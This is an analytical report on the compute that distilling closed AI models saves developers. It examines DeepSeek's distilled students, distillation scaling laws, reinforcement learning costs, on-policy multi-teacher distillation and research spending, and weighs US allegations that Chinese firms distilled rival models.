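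Base models also improved between 2023 and 2025, so reasoning traces can't account for all of the improvement. DeepSeek says that V3's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and with it many examples of reasoning. A student already pretrained on such text may need only a little more training to use it well.

Providers of closed models don't intend to reveal full reasoning traces. According to Lambert, distillers get the traces by working around the intended behaviour of the API, and answers without them would be very hard to train on. The worked example's 100 billion tokens would therefore be much less useful for training if they held only final answers.

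### How the results depend on student size

DeepSeek's distillation of R1 is a useful test of student size because six students learned from the same 804,745 examples. DeepSeek started from open-weight models in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and used only supervised fine-tuning. The scores below are percentages from *DeepSeek-R1*. MATH-500 tests mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests contest programming. The GPU-hours are estimates for two to three passes over 4.3 billion tokens, using the 6 × N × D rule and 25% utilisation.

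| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | H800 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | – |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 4,100–6,100 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1,900–2,800 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 800–1,200 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 460–700 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 400–600 |
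| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 90–130 |

Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student would have cost between $3,700 and $5,600 at $2 an hour. That student scored within about 10 points of its teacher on all four tests. The 14-billion-parameter student did almost as well, but scores fell steeply below that size, more in science than in routine mathematics. The smallest student scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH-500 but less than half as high on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%.

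A student's score depends on more than its size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored lower on AIME than the Qwen student with fewer than half as many parameters. The two smallest Qwen students also had an advantage in mathematics because DeepSeek built them on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for it.

These tests cover subjects in which a program can often check the answer, and they give little evidence about general knowledge. Epoch AI notes that small distilled models, such as OpenAI's "mini" versions, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. The Epoch AI author would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad range of abilities. A company that wants to match a leading closed model in every area therefore probably needs a large student, which requires the memory and serving capacity of a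 large model.

DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-parameter model could do as well without a teacher. It trained the same Qwen base with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model, and also scored lower on the other three tests. DeepSeek said that reinforcement learning after distillation could substantially improve the students, but left that work to other researchers.

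### Larger and smaller sets of examples

Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on their final set, OpenThoughts3, which held 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. They often collected 16 different answers to one question, which proved a good way to enlarge the set when questions were scarce. After five passes through the set, the student solved 53% of the AIME 2025 problems, 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's student of the same size.

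The size of the improvement depends partly on who tested DeepSeek's student. Guha and colleagues reported a lead of 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond, but they measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2%, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Against DeepSeek's figure, the lead is less than 5 points. The lead in mathematics depends less on who ran the test. On AIME 2024, Guha and colleagues' student scored 69.0%, while DeepSeek's student scored 51.3% in their test and 55.5% in DeepSeek's.

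If the examples were as long as DeepSeek's, the final run would have taken about 1,500 H800 GPU-hours. Each experiment used 31,600 examples and would have taken about 40 GPU-hours, so the whole series would have taken at least 40,000. Finding the recipe would have taken over 25 times as much compute as using it. A developer can avoid most of the compute spent on experiments by adopting the published recipe, although a new type of task may need new experiments.

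Training a 32-billion-parameter student for one pass over the 20-billion-token fine-tuning set from *Olmo 3* (2025) would take around 4,300 H800 GPU-hours. Olmo 3's reasoning model of that size came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on reasoning tests after training on one-sixth as many tokens in total. Its developers changed much more than the fine-tuning data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

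*s1* (2025) used only 1,000 examples, selected from 59,000. At DeepSeek's average length, one pass over 1,000 examples would take little more than one GPU-hour, even for the student in the worked example. A set that small can't contain much new mathematics, so it probably works by getting a model to use what it learned in pretraining.

Evidence suggests that students trained on such small sets could score much higher with more examples. Guha and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between the size of the set and the student's scores, from 316 examples to 31,600. The *s1* team also tried to control how long its model reasoned, by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. Guojun Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that longer reasoning appeared to help largely because the cut-offs made the shorter answers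 worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning, by contrast, learned to reason for longer and exceeded their earlier best scores.

### A scaling law for distillation

These experiments cover only particular students and teachers. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula to predict the result, training models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their students learned from scratch by matching the teacher's full probabilities, so the formula describes distillation in pretraining and can't give exact figures for fine-tuning on a closed model's text.

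The formula predicts the student's loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token of ordinary text. Lower is better. In slightly simplified notation, it reads:

L_S = L_T + G × K

K = (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

G = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁)

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student and D the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants the researchers fitted to their experiments.

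The product G × K is the part of the loss that comes from imperfect imitation. K gets smaller as the student gets larger or sees more tokens, so a student with unlimited capacity and data would match the teacher's loss. In the formula, the teacher's size and training data matter only through the teacher's loss. The formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%, including for stronger models than those used to fit it.

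G explains how a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. When the teacher is far ahead of the student, the expression in square brackets is close to 1, and the formula reduces to:

L_S ≈ L_T + K ÷ L_T^c₀

Improving the teacher lowers the first term but raises the second. The increase outweighs the decrease once c₀ × K is greater than L_T^(c₀ + 1), which happens sooner for a small student or one with little data, because its K is larger. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. They found that the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities kept growing as the teacher improved, and eventually this hurt the student more than the better teacher helped it.

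The researchers also asked when distillation is the better use of compute. By the rules of thumb used earlier, distillation takes 6 × N × D to train the student, plus 2 × N_T × D to run the teacher, plus 6 × N_T × D_T if the teacher needs training first, where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. If a developer wants only one student and has no teacher, ordinary training always gives a better model for the same compute. Distillation can give a better model when the teacher already exists or has other uses, but ordinary training catches up given enough tokens or compute, even if the teacher's compute isn't counted. The larger the student, the more tokens or compute it takes to catch up.

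A company distilling a closed model uses a teacher that already exists and runs on the provider's chips. This is the study's most favourable case in terms of the company's own compute, although the company gets only text, not the probabilities that the study's students learned from.

### Choosing a teacher for text

Guha and colleagues found something similar to the capacity gap when they trained on text. They compared R1 with QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, as teachers for the same 7-billion-parameter student. R1 scored higher than QwQ on several tests, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But students trained on QwQ's answers scored higher on average than those trained on R1's, by 1.9 points when the answers were to programming questions and by 2.6 when they were to maths questions.

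But a weaker teacher isn't better in general. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored more than 10 points lower than R1's students. The experiment also doesn't show whether R1's students did worse because of a capacity gap or because QwQ's way of writing out its reasoning was easier to learn from.

Lambert reports that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams have had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. A company could therefore pay for millions of answers from the most expensive closed model and get a worse student than it would have from a free open-weight teacher. Lambert thinks a frontier teacher is most valuable when a model is being trained for a new field in which US developers are far ahead, such as research-level physics, which the CritPt benchmark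 tests. An open-weight teacher may not solve enough problems in such a field to provide good examples.

### The base model

Fine-tuning takes little compute only because the student has already been pretrained. DeepSeek started its small students from Qwen and Llama models, and Guha and colleagues started theirs from Qwen. A company could do the same with a much larger student by downloading DeepSeek-V3's base model, avoiding the 2.66 million GPU-hours DeepSeek used to pretrain it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* likewise argued in 2023 that one group can easily copy another's behaviour if their base models are equally good, but that imitation does little to make up for a weaker base.

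Even the base model may have learned from other companies' models. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3's base only on web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic text. But some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. A developer doesn't need a campaign to collect answers for this kind of learning, but it still needs the compute for the pretraining run.

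Developers who download their base models also depend on what other companies choose to publish. *Olmo 3* notes that Alibaba did not release the base model of Qwen 3 32B, and Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving further towards closed releases. A company that wants a better base model than any it can download has to pretrain one. DeepSeek and Alibaba both pretrain their own, so fine-tuning on a teacher's answers adds little to the compute they already use.

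## The reinforcement learning and experiments that remain

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers gives the student a good start, but developers now do much of their training after it. Lambert describes the first fine-tuning set as the beginning of a long process in which the developer generates and filters more data, then improves the model with extensive reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, likewise treats distilled data mostly as a starting point and attributes the big gains in ability to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

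DeepSeek's experience with its own models supports this. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists too little compute after pretraining as one of three reasons open models lagged behind closed ones on hard tasks. For V3.2, the company trained specialist models in mathematics, programming and other fields, then trained a general model on their answers. The general model scored slightly below the specialists until reinforcement learning closed the gap.

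### One round of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that repeats the same step thousands of times. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the settings for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that the company trained without a teacher. In each step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times, producing 512 answers of up to 32,768 tokens each.

Next, each attempt gets a score R. For a maths problem, a program can give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

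A = R − mean(R)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25, so A is 0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. The optimiser adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts get the same score, A is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although they took just as much compute to generate. To avoid this waste, *Motif 3* (2026), which trained a Korean model with 314 billion parameters, had the model try each candidate question four to eight times before training and dropped the questions it never solved or solved too consistently.

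The algorithm also limits how far one batch can move the model. For each token, it divides the probability under the new weights by the probability under the weights that generated the attempt. Once this ratio leaves a narrow range (0.8 to 1.28 for most of Motif 3's single-turn training), moving it further out brings no more reward. The updated model then generates new attempts for the next round.

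A developer can't buy these attempts from another company. Every update changes what the model would write, so its old attempts soon stop reflecting what it would write now. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with pretraining and fine-tuning, which use fixed data. Motif 3's developers discarded attempts that were more than one update old. DeepSeek found that wrong attempts can mislead or destabilise training if the current model would be unlikely to write them, and excluded them from V3.2's training. Claude's answers would usually be even further from what the student would write, and they come without the probabilities that the ratio needs. Interconnects therefore considers distillation harder now that the best models need reinforcement learning at scale.

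### Why generation takes most of the chip time

By the rules of thumb, writing an attempt takes a third as many operations as training on it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But generation still takes most of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) found that it took about 70% of the time in each step, while scoring took 5 to 13% and updating the weights took 21 to 23%. Other measurements of generation's share range from 49% in one of the tests in *Rollout Efficiency* to 91% for a maths model in *History Rhymes* (2025).

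*RollPacker*'s shares imply that the chips perform operations about a tenth as fast when generating as when training. If they reach 25% utilisation in training, utilisation averages about 7% over the whole step.

This is partly because the chips wait for data from memory while the model writes, and partly because answers differ greatly in length. In *RollPacker*'s tasks, three-quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to 16,000, and chips that finished early sat idle until the batch was done. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that in one 32-billion-parameter training run, the chips spent half their time on average waiting for the slowest worker.

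Denain and Wu put utilisation in reinforcement learning at 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. Published figures from developers vary even more. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP over 4,000 GPU-hours for all training after pretraining, which is about 8% of an Nvidia A100's peak throughput. *Thomson* (2026) estimates 35% and 56% for its two reinforcement learning stages, with wide margins, from measurements on a smaller model. The estimates below use 5 to 20%, which includes the 7% and 8% figures and allows for more efficient systems. At 1%, the same operations would take five times as many GPU-hours as at 5%.

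### The size of a recent reinforcement learning stage

DeepSeek-V3.2 is a convenient comparison because it has 37 billion active parameters, like the student in the worked example. DeepSeek says the model's compute budget after pretraining exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours to pretrain V3, and 10% of that is about 266,000 GPU-hours, or $533,000 at $2 an hour. The table compares this figure with two earlier DeepSeek models of the same size.

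| Model | Published | H800 GPU-hours after pretraining | Multiple of one fine-tuning pass (25,000 GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 41,000 | 1.6 |
| R1, with R1-Zero and data creation | January 2025 | 147,000 | 5.9 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | more than 266,000 | more than 10.7 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model, with reinforcement learning alone and used it to produce some of R1's first examples. The V3.2 figure covers fine-tuning, the specialists and the final reinforcement learning stage, and DeepSeek doesn't give a breakdown. The figure may also be too low, because DeepSeek trained V3.2 on a further 946 billion tokens before these stages. Counting those tokens as pretraining would raise 10% of pretraining compute to about 283,000 GPU-hours.

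At 5 to 20% utilisation, 266,000 GPU-hours would yield 4.7 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²³ operations, or two to nine times as many as one fine-tuning pass. Because utilisation is this low, reinforcement learning occupies chips for longer than its operation count suggests. A cluster of 256 H800s could finish the fine-tuning in about four days but would need 43 days for the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 would need five to six days for the reinforcement learning.

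Small projects show a similar imbalance. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which builds on existing models, the main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, while continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training took 327 in total.

If the attempts in DeepSeek's Qwen run averaged 5,355 tokens, like DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples, 10,000 steps at the run's batch size would have produced roughly 27 billion tokens. Generating those tokens and training on them would take roughly 7 × 10²¹ operations, or 10,000 to 39,000 GPU-hours.

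Training on agentic tasks also needs computers on which the model can act. Motif 3 could take up to 100 turns and an hour on each terminal task. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's system for such tasks manages hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once, mostly on ordinary processors.

### A closed model as grader

A stronger model can contribute to another model's reinforcement learning by grading its attempts rather than writing them. Anthropic said that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges included tasks in which Claude graded answers against a rubric, serving as the reward model for reinforcement learning. A closed interface is enough because the grader only has to read an attempt and return a score.

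Technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important to performance. Lambert disagrees because he thinks the strongest closed models are too expensive to use this way and grading is too messy to bring a large gain. He thinks DeepSeek was probably running a small experiment or collecting data to start off a model of its own. He considered live grading extremely unlikely because DeepSeek had spread its access so widely.

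The February numbers support him. Even if DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges for grading, they would have covered only 293 steps at 512 attempts per step, and V3.2's reinforcement learning ran for thousands. But Anthropic later counted 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July 2026, enough to grade more than 23,000 such steps. The volume no longer rules out a full training run, though it doesn't show that one took place.

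Cost is still an obstacle. At 5 to 20% utilisation, V3.2's budget would cover 160 to 640 billion tokens of attempts. Having Claude Opus read them at $5 per million tokens would cost $0.8 to $3.2 million, more than the estimated $533,000 for the whole stage. A developer could spend much less by having Claude grade only the attempts that programs can't. DeepSeek used rules to score V3.2's reasoning and agentic tasks, and a model to grade general tasks.

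Developers can also run their own grader. An open-weight model with 37 billion active parameters could read the same attempts in 13,000 to 53,000 H800 GPU-hours at 25% utilisation, for $27,000 to $106,000, plus the cost of writing its verdicts. Thomson's developers set aside 32 Nvidia B200 chips for grading throughout each reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek had V4 grade its own attempts during training, and trained it to grade better at the same time. A closed grader may give better scores, but a developer that loses access to one can continue training with its own.

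### A closed model as a source of tasks

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks, each with a way to score the result. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. Developers can use a closed model's API to generate such tasks, along with reference solutions and test programs.

DeepSeek used one of its own older models, DeepSeek-V2.5, for similar work on R1. It collected 7,655 programming contest problems and had the older model write programs to generate test inputs for them. It then ran known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, and chose tests that exposed errors in incorrect solutions.

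If a closed model took 20 steps to build each task, building 85,000 tasks would cost about $187,000 at the 11 cents per coding step in the TraceLab recordings. The developer could reuse the tasks for later models, whereas a grade applies to only one attempt. Writing tasks may therefore be a better use of a limited number of queries than grading, although the student still has to write every attempt on the developer's chips.

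Closed models can also help identify difficult tasks. One of Motif 3's specialists trained on questions that GPT and Claude Opus models often fail to answer.

### On-policy distillation and its many teachers

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token that the student writes. In a common version, the training signal for a token y is:

A = log p_teacher(y) − log p_student(y)

If the student gave the token a probability of 5% and the teacher gave it 20%, A is about +1.4, and training makes the token more probable. If the probabilities are swapped, A is about −1.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens, so the student learns much more from each attempt when a teacher scores every token.

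In 2026, several developers adopted a version with more than one teacher. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), by the Chinese company Xiaomi, proposed it because reinforcement learning that improves one skill often makes another worse. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a general model, then makes several copies and trains each with reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. Finally, the general model attempts tasks from all the fields, and each specialist scores the tokens of the attempts in its own field. The number of specialists ranges from two in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) to more than ten for DeepSeek-V4.

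Ma and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The final student closed 94% of the gap between the fine-tuned model and its specialist teachers, compared with 88% for mixed reinforcement learning, which trains on all fields at once. The student matched its teacher in instruction following after about 25,000 attempts, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 attempts in each field to get close.

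Those savings apply only to the last stage. Each specialist had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 attempts of its own. Similarly, DeepSeek replaced DeepSeek-V4's mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with on-policy distillation, but still trained every specialist with reinforcement learning first.

Even the last stage may not need on-policy training. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared on-policy training with carefully configured fine-tuning on the specialists' saved answers and with merging the specialists' weights directly. Both were efficient alternatives, although merging worked less well for smaller models and for specialists with overlapping skills. Either could save a developer compute on combining its specialists, but the developer would still have to train them.

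A text-only API can't supply the teacher for this method, because it doesn't return the teacher's probabilities. Motif 3 used the simplest version, which needs one probability per token. DeepSeek found that this version often made training unstable, so for V4 it used the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. Teacher and student also need to divide text into the same tokens to be compared directly, but companies use different vocabularies. Motif 3's has 220,160 entries and DeepSeek-V4's has 129,280.

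A workaround that needs only a closed model's text gives that model some influence over on-policy training. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* trains an additional model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewards the student for answers that look like the teacher's. The developer's chips still have to run the student and the additional model.

### Running the teacher

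The standard method requires the developer to run the teacher on chips it controls. This adds fairly little compute, since the teacher only reads the student's attempts. If the student in the worked example wrote 100 billion tokens, writing them and training on them would take 42,000 to 166,000 H800 GPU-hours at 5 to 20% utilisation. A teacher with the same number of active parameters could score them in about 8,300 GPU-hours at 25% utilisation, for $17,000. In Xiaomi's system, the teacher scored finished attempts while the student was still writing others, so scoring added almost no time.

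Memory is a bigger constraint. A teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs at least 16 H800s to hold its weights at 16 bits, in addition to the chips for the student. Developers with many teachers load them in turn. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each in ordinary server memory and loading only one onto the GPUs at a time. Each attempt goes to a single teacher, so using twelve teachers takes no more operations than using one.

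Developers could use another company's open-weight model as the teacher, but a stronger teacher can hurt the student here, as in fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with a much larger Qwen model that was better at mathematics. Before this stage, the student scored 45.4% on AIME 2025 and 54.5% on AIME 2026. It reached 51.5% and 65.3% with the original specialist, but only 45.6% and 51.6% with the larger model. In a version that used the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, training collapsed and the student scored below 1% on both tests.

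Ma and colleagues blame the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities, which was almost five times as large at the start with the outside teacher. Alibaba's Qwen3 team has successfully used large teachers to train small students, so the problem can be avoided. But *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* notes that the teachers in the new multi-teacher systems are usually the same size as the student and started from the same base. A company makes such teachers with its own reinforcement learning. Answers from a closed model can improve the fine-tuned model that the teachers start from, but they can't replace that reinforcement learning.

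### The experiments behind a final run

The GPU-hours for a finished model leave out most of the compute a company uses for research. Companies test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data, restart runs that fail and train models they never release. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, failed reinforcement learning runs used another 775 GPU-hours, almost half as much as the successful runs used.

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much of MiniMax's and Z.ai's research and development compute went to final training runs, and took the figure for OpenAI from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated training cost of models released one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's research before they release it. They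 converted the number of operations used to train each model into dollars, and ran 50,000 simulations that varied utilisation, chip prices and, where developers had disclosed too little, the number of operations.

| Company | Research compute spending | Period | Share for final training runs | Other research spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% | $9.40 |
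| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% | $7.10 |

These are shares of spending. Research often uses chips less efficiently than a final run, so experiments may account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending. Z.ai's disclosed figure leaves out computers it owns, so its true share for final runs could be lower than 12.3%.

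It would take about 3 million GPU-hours and cost $5.9 million to pretrain the student in the worked example, fine-tune it once and give it a reinforcement learning stage like V3.2's. The research behind such a run would cost another $20 million to $56 million at the ratios in the table. DeepSeek has not published comparable figures, so its ratio could be quite different.

Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, since they can learn what works from publications, rumours and the leaders' models. Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and that Anthropic accused MiniMax of the largest of the three campaigns it described in February 2026. But Z.ai was also behind the leaders, and its share was close to OpenAI's.

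MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimated its training cost at between $5 million and $51 million, with 90% confidence. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, which makes it hard to distinguish from the other two. They consider 12.2% a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final training runs but couldn't remove the research behind them.

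Some or all of the copying may also have happened after MiniMax spent the money in the table, because its figures end in September 2025 and Anthropic did not date the campaign it reported the following February. Even if the copying happened earlier, three companies are too few to separate the effect of distillation from differences in products and research strategy.

Distillation also creates research work. Interconnects describes fitting a teacher model's answers into a developer's own training as fundamentally a research problem. Epoch AI observed in April 2026 that MiniMax and Z.ai were still spending much more on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they had learned from the leading developers had not removed the need to experiment.

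## How much compute distillation saves in all

Developers that distil a closed model still pretrain a student, run reinforcement learning and pay for experiments, so distillation saves compute only if it lets them do less of this work. To measure the saving, compare two developers that reach the same ability, one with a stronger model to learn from and one without:

saving = compute needed without the teacher ÷ compute needed with it

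A saving of 5 means a developer with a teacher needs a fifth as much compute as one without. This counts only the developer's own compute, since the provider's chips produce the teacher's answers. No company has published two versions of a leading model, one built with a teacher and one without, so every estimate relies on a rougher comparison.

### Why estimates differ so much

DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model comes close to such a comparison. By the earlier estimates, reinforcement learning alone took 10,000 to 39,000 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning on R1's answers took 1,900 to 2,800 and gave higher scores. Without counting pretraining, distillation therefore cut compute by a factor of roughly 4 to 20, and the saving would be larger at equal scores. But both versions started from the same pretrained base model. Pretraining a model of that size on as much text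 as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on would take about 2.3 million GPU-hours, and including those hours reduces the saving to less than 2% of the total.

The worked example gives a similar result. A reinforcement learning stage like V3.2's makes up about 9% of the total GPU-hours for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even if a teacher's answers could replace that whole stage, the total would fall only by a factor of 1.1. A several-fold saving requires less pretraining or fewer experiments. At Denain and Wu's estimated research costs, halving the experiments would cut total spending by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8.

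A developer can do less pretraining if a small model trained on good answers matches a larger one trained without them. How much smaller the model can be depends on the task. Competition mathematics mostly requires a limited set of methods and long, careful reasoning, which a student model can learn from written examples. Broad factual knowledge takes up space in the weights, and a few billion tokens of answers can't supply much of it.

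Benchmarks can therefore overstate the saving if they mostly test what distillation teaches well. A developer can also raise a model's scores by choosing distillation prompts that resemble the tests. Some tests are too easy to separate good models. On MATH-500, for example, R1 scores 97.3%, so a better model could score at most 2.7 points higher.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and the compute needed for narrow tasks by much more. It was asking whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation cut the compute needed three- to fivefold, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute would still have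 the equivalent of only a third to a half of it.

The evidence comes from three sets of models. For the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Such a large gap between the two tests suggests that neither measures the saving on general ability.

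Epoch AI therefore looked for students that kept about 95% of their teacher's performance across many subjects. None of the six R1 students met that standard on AIME, GPQA Diamond or LiveCodeBench, although even the 7-billion-parameter one met it on MATH-500. According to a footnote, these students had access to R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. If DeepSeek's description is right, the results apply more directly to companies that buy answers through an API.

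Olmo 3 is the second piece of evidence. Models of the same size need the same compute per token, so training on a sixth as many tokens saves close to sixfold in training compute. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the saving from distillation, because distillation was only one of the changes. The figure leaves out the compute for generating synthetic text. That makes sense when estimating what a distiller saves, because most of that text is generated on the provider's chips.

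The third comparison is between OpenAI's full-size models and their "mini" versions. Epoch AI infers from the models' speed that the mini versions may have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but their everyday questions may not show how the models differ on hard tasks. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and GPT-5 mini scored 144.2, slightly below the 145.1 of Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models of 2025. Voters therefore barely noticed a difference about as large as the one between GPT-5 and the leading Chinese models.

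These comparisons measure different things (pretraining compute, training tokens and parameters), and Epoch AI says it is unclear how they translate into total compute. None of them includes the compute a developer saves by avoiding experiments. The OpenAI developers also owned the teacher, so they could use its probabilities or train teacher and student together. Meta trained some Llama 4 models together with their much larger teacher, and these students saw as much data as the teacher did. A customer of a closed API would find that hard to copy.

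Saving compute through distillation helps a company catch up only if its rivals don't get the same benefit. The leading US developers also distil their own models. They can do so before releasing them, and they can withhold their strongest models from the public. A reasonable estimate is that a good teacher model reduces the compute needed several-fold, but access to a rival's API may save less.

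### How much do Chinese developers depend on it?

The NSA, CISA and FBI concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They add in their summary that it significantly shortens development and lowers the cost of training, but give no figure for either. The number of requests shows that the companies valued the answers, but not how much worse their models would have been without them.

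The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained by distillation. The figure is misleading, but probably more because it leaves out research. At Denain and Wu's ratios, the research behind a $5.6 million run would cost another $19 million to $53 million, while 100 billion tokens of Claude Opus output would cost $2.5 million at 2026 list prices. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* that people compared DeepSeek's spending on one item with OpenAI's spending on everything. When the same items are compared, DeepSeek still spent less, but by a much smaller margin.

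In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Zyphra researcher Beren Millidge argues that people have oversold the effect of distillation. He thinks cutting off Chinese companies' access to it wouldn't hamper them massively, because most of the gains come from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that a model can learn to reason without any examples from a teacher. According to Millidge, the usual bottlenecks in reinforcement learning are finding varied tasks, scoring reliably and keeping training stable, and a company has to work these out for itself.

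Instead of learning from a teacher model, a company's model could attempt each problem many times and train on its own best answers, or it could train on solutions written by human experts, who already write them for Western developers. Millidge says that distilling from a model is vastly cheaper than paying experts, and that training on a model's own best attempts uses compute somewhat inefficiently. So even if he is right that Chinese companies could manage without US models, they would need more money or more chips, and export controls make chips harder to get.

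Lambert thinks the benefit of distillation is shrinking. Before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, fine-tuning provided much more of the improvement over the base model, so a better teacher made a bigger difference. The increase in DeepSeek's post-training compute from V3 to V3.2 fits this account. But a small share of the compute can still matter a lot, because a little good data early can make later training work much better.

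Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, expects a different outcome than Millidge does. He argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as providers get better at detecting and stopping distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If a provider cut off a company completely, we could judge who was right from the company's next models.

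### DeepSeek's models and their alleged teachers

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period in which the advisory says DeepSeek distilled them. The advisory lists twelve alleged teachers, and DeepSeek has used the names V3 and R1 for several versions. The table compares the release dates in Epoch AI's data with the advisory's list.

| DeepSeek version | Released | Alleged teachers that became available since the previous version |
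|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | None |
| V3 (March update) | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 (24 February) |
| R1 (May update) | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (25 March), Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview (17 April), Claude Sonnet 4 (22 May) |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4 (9 July), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August) |
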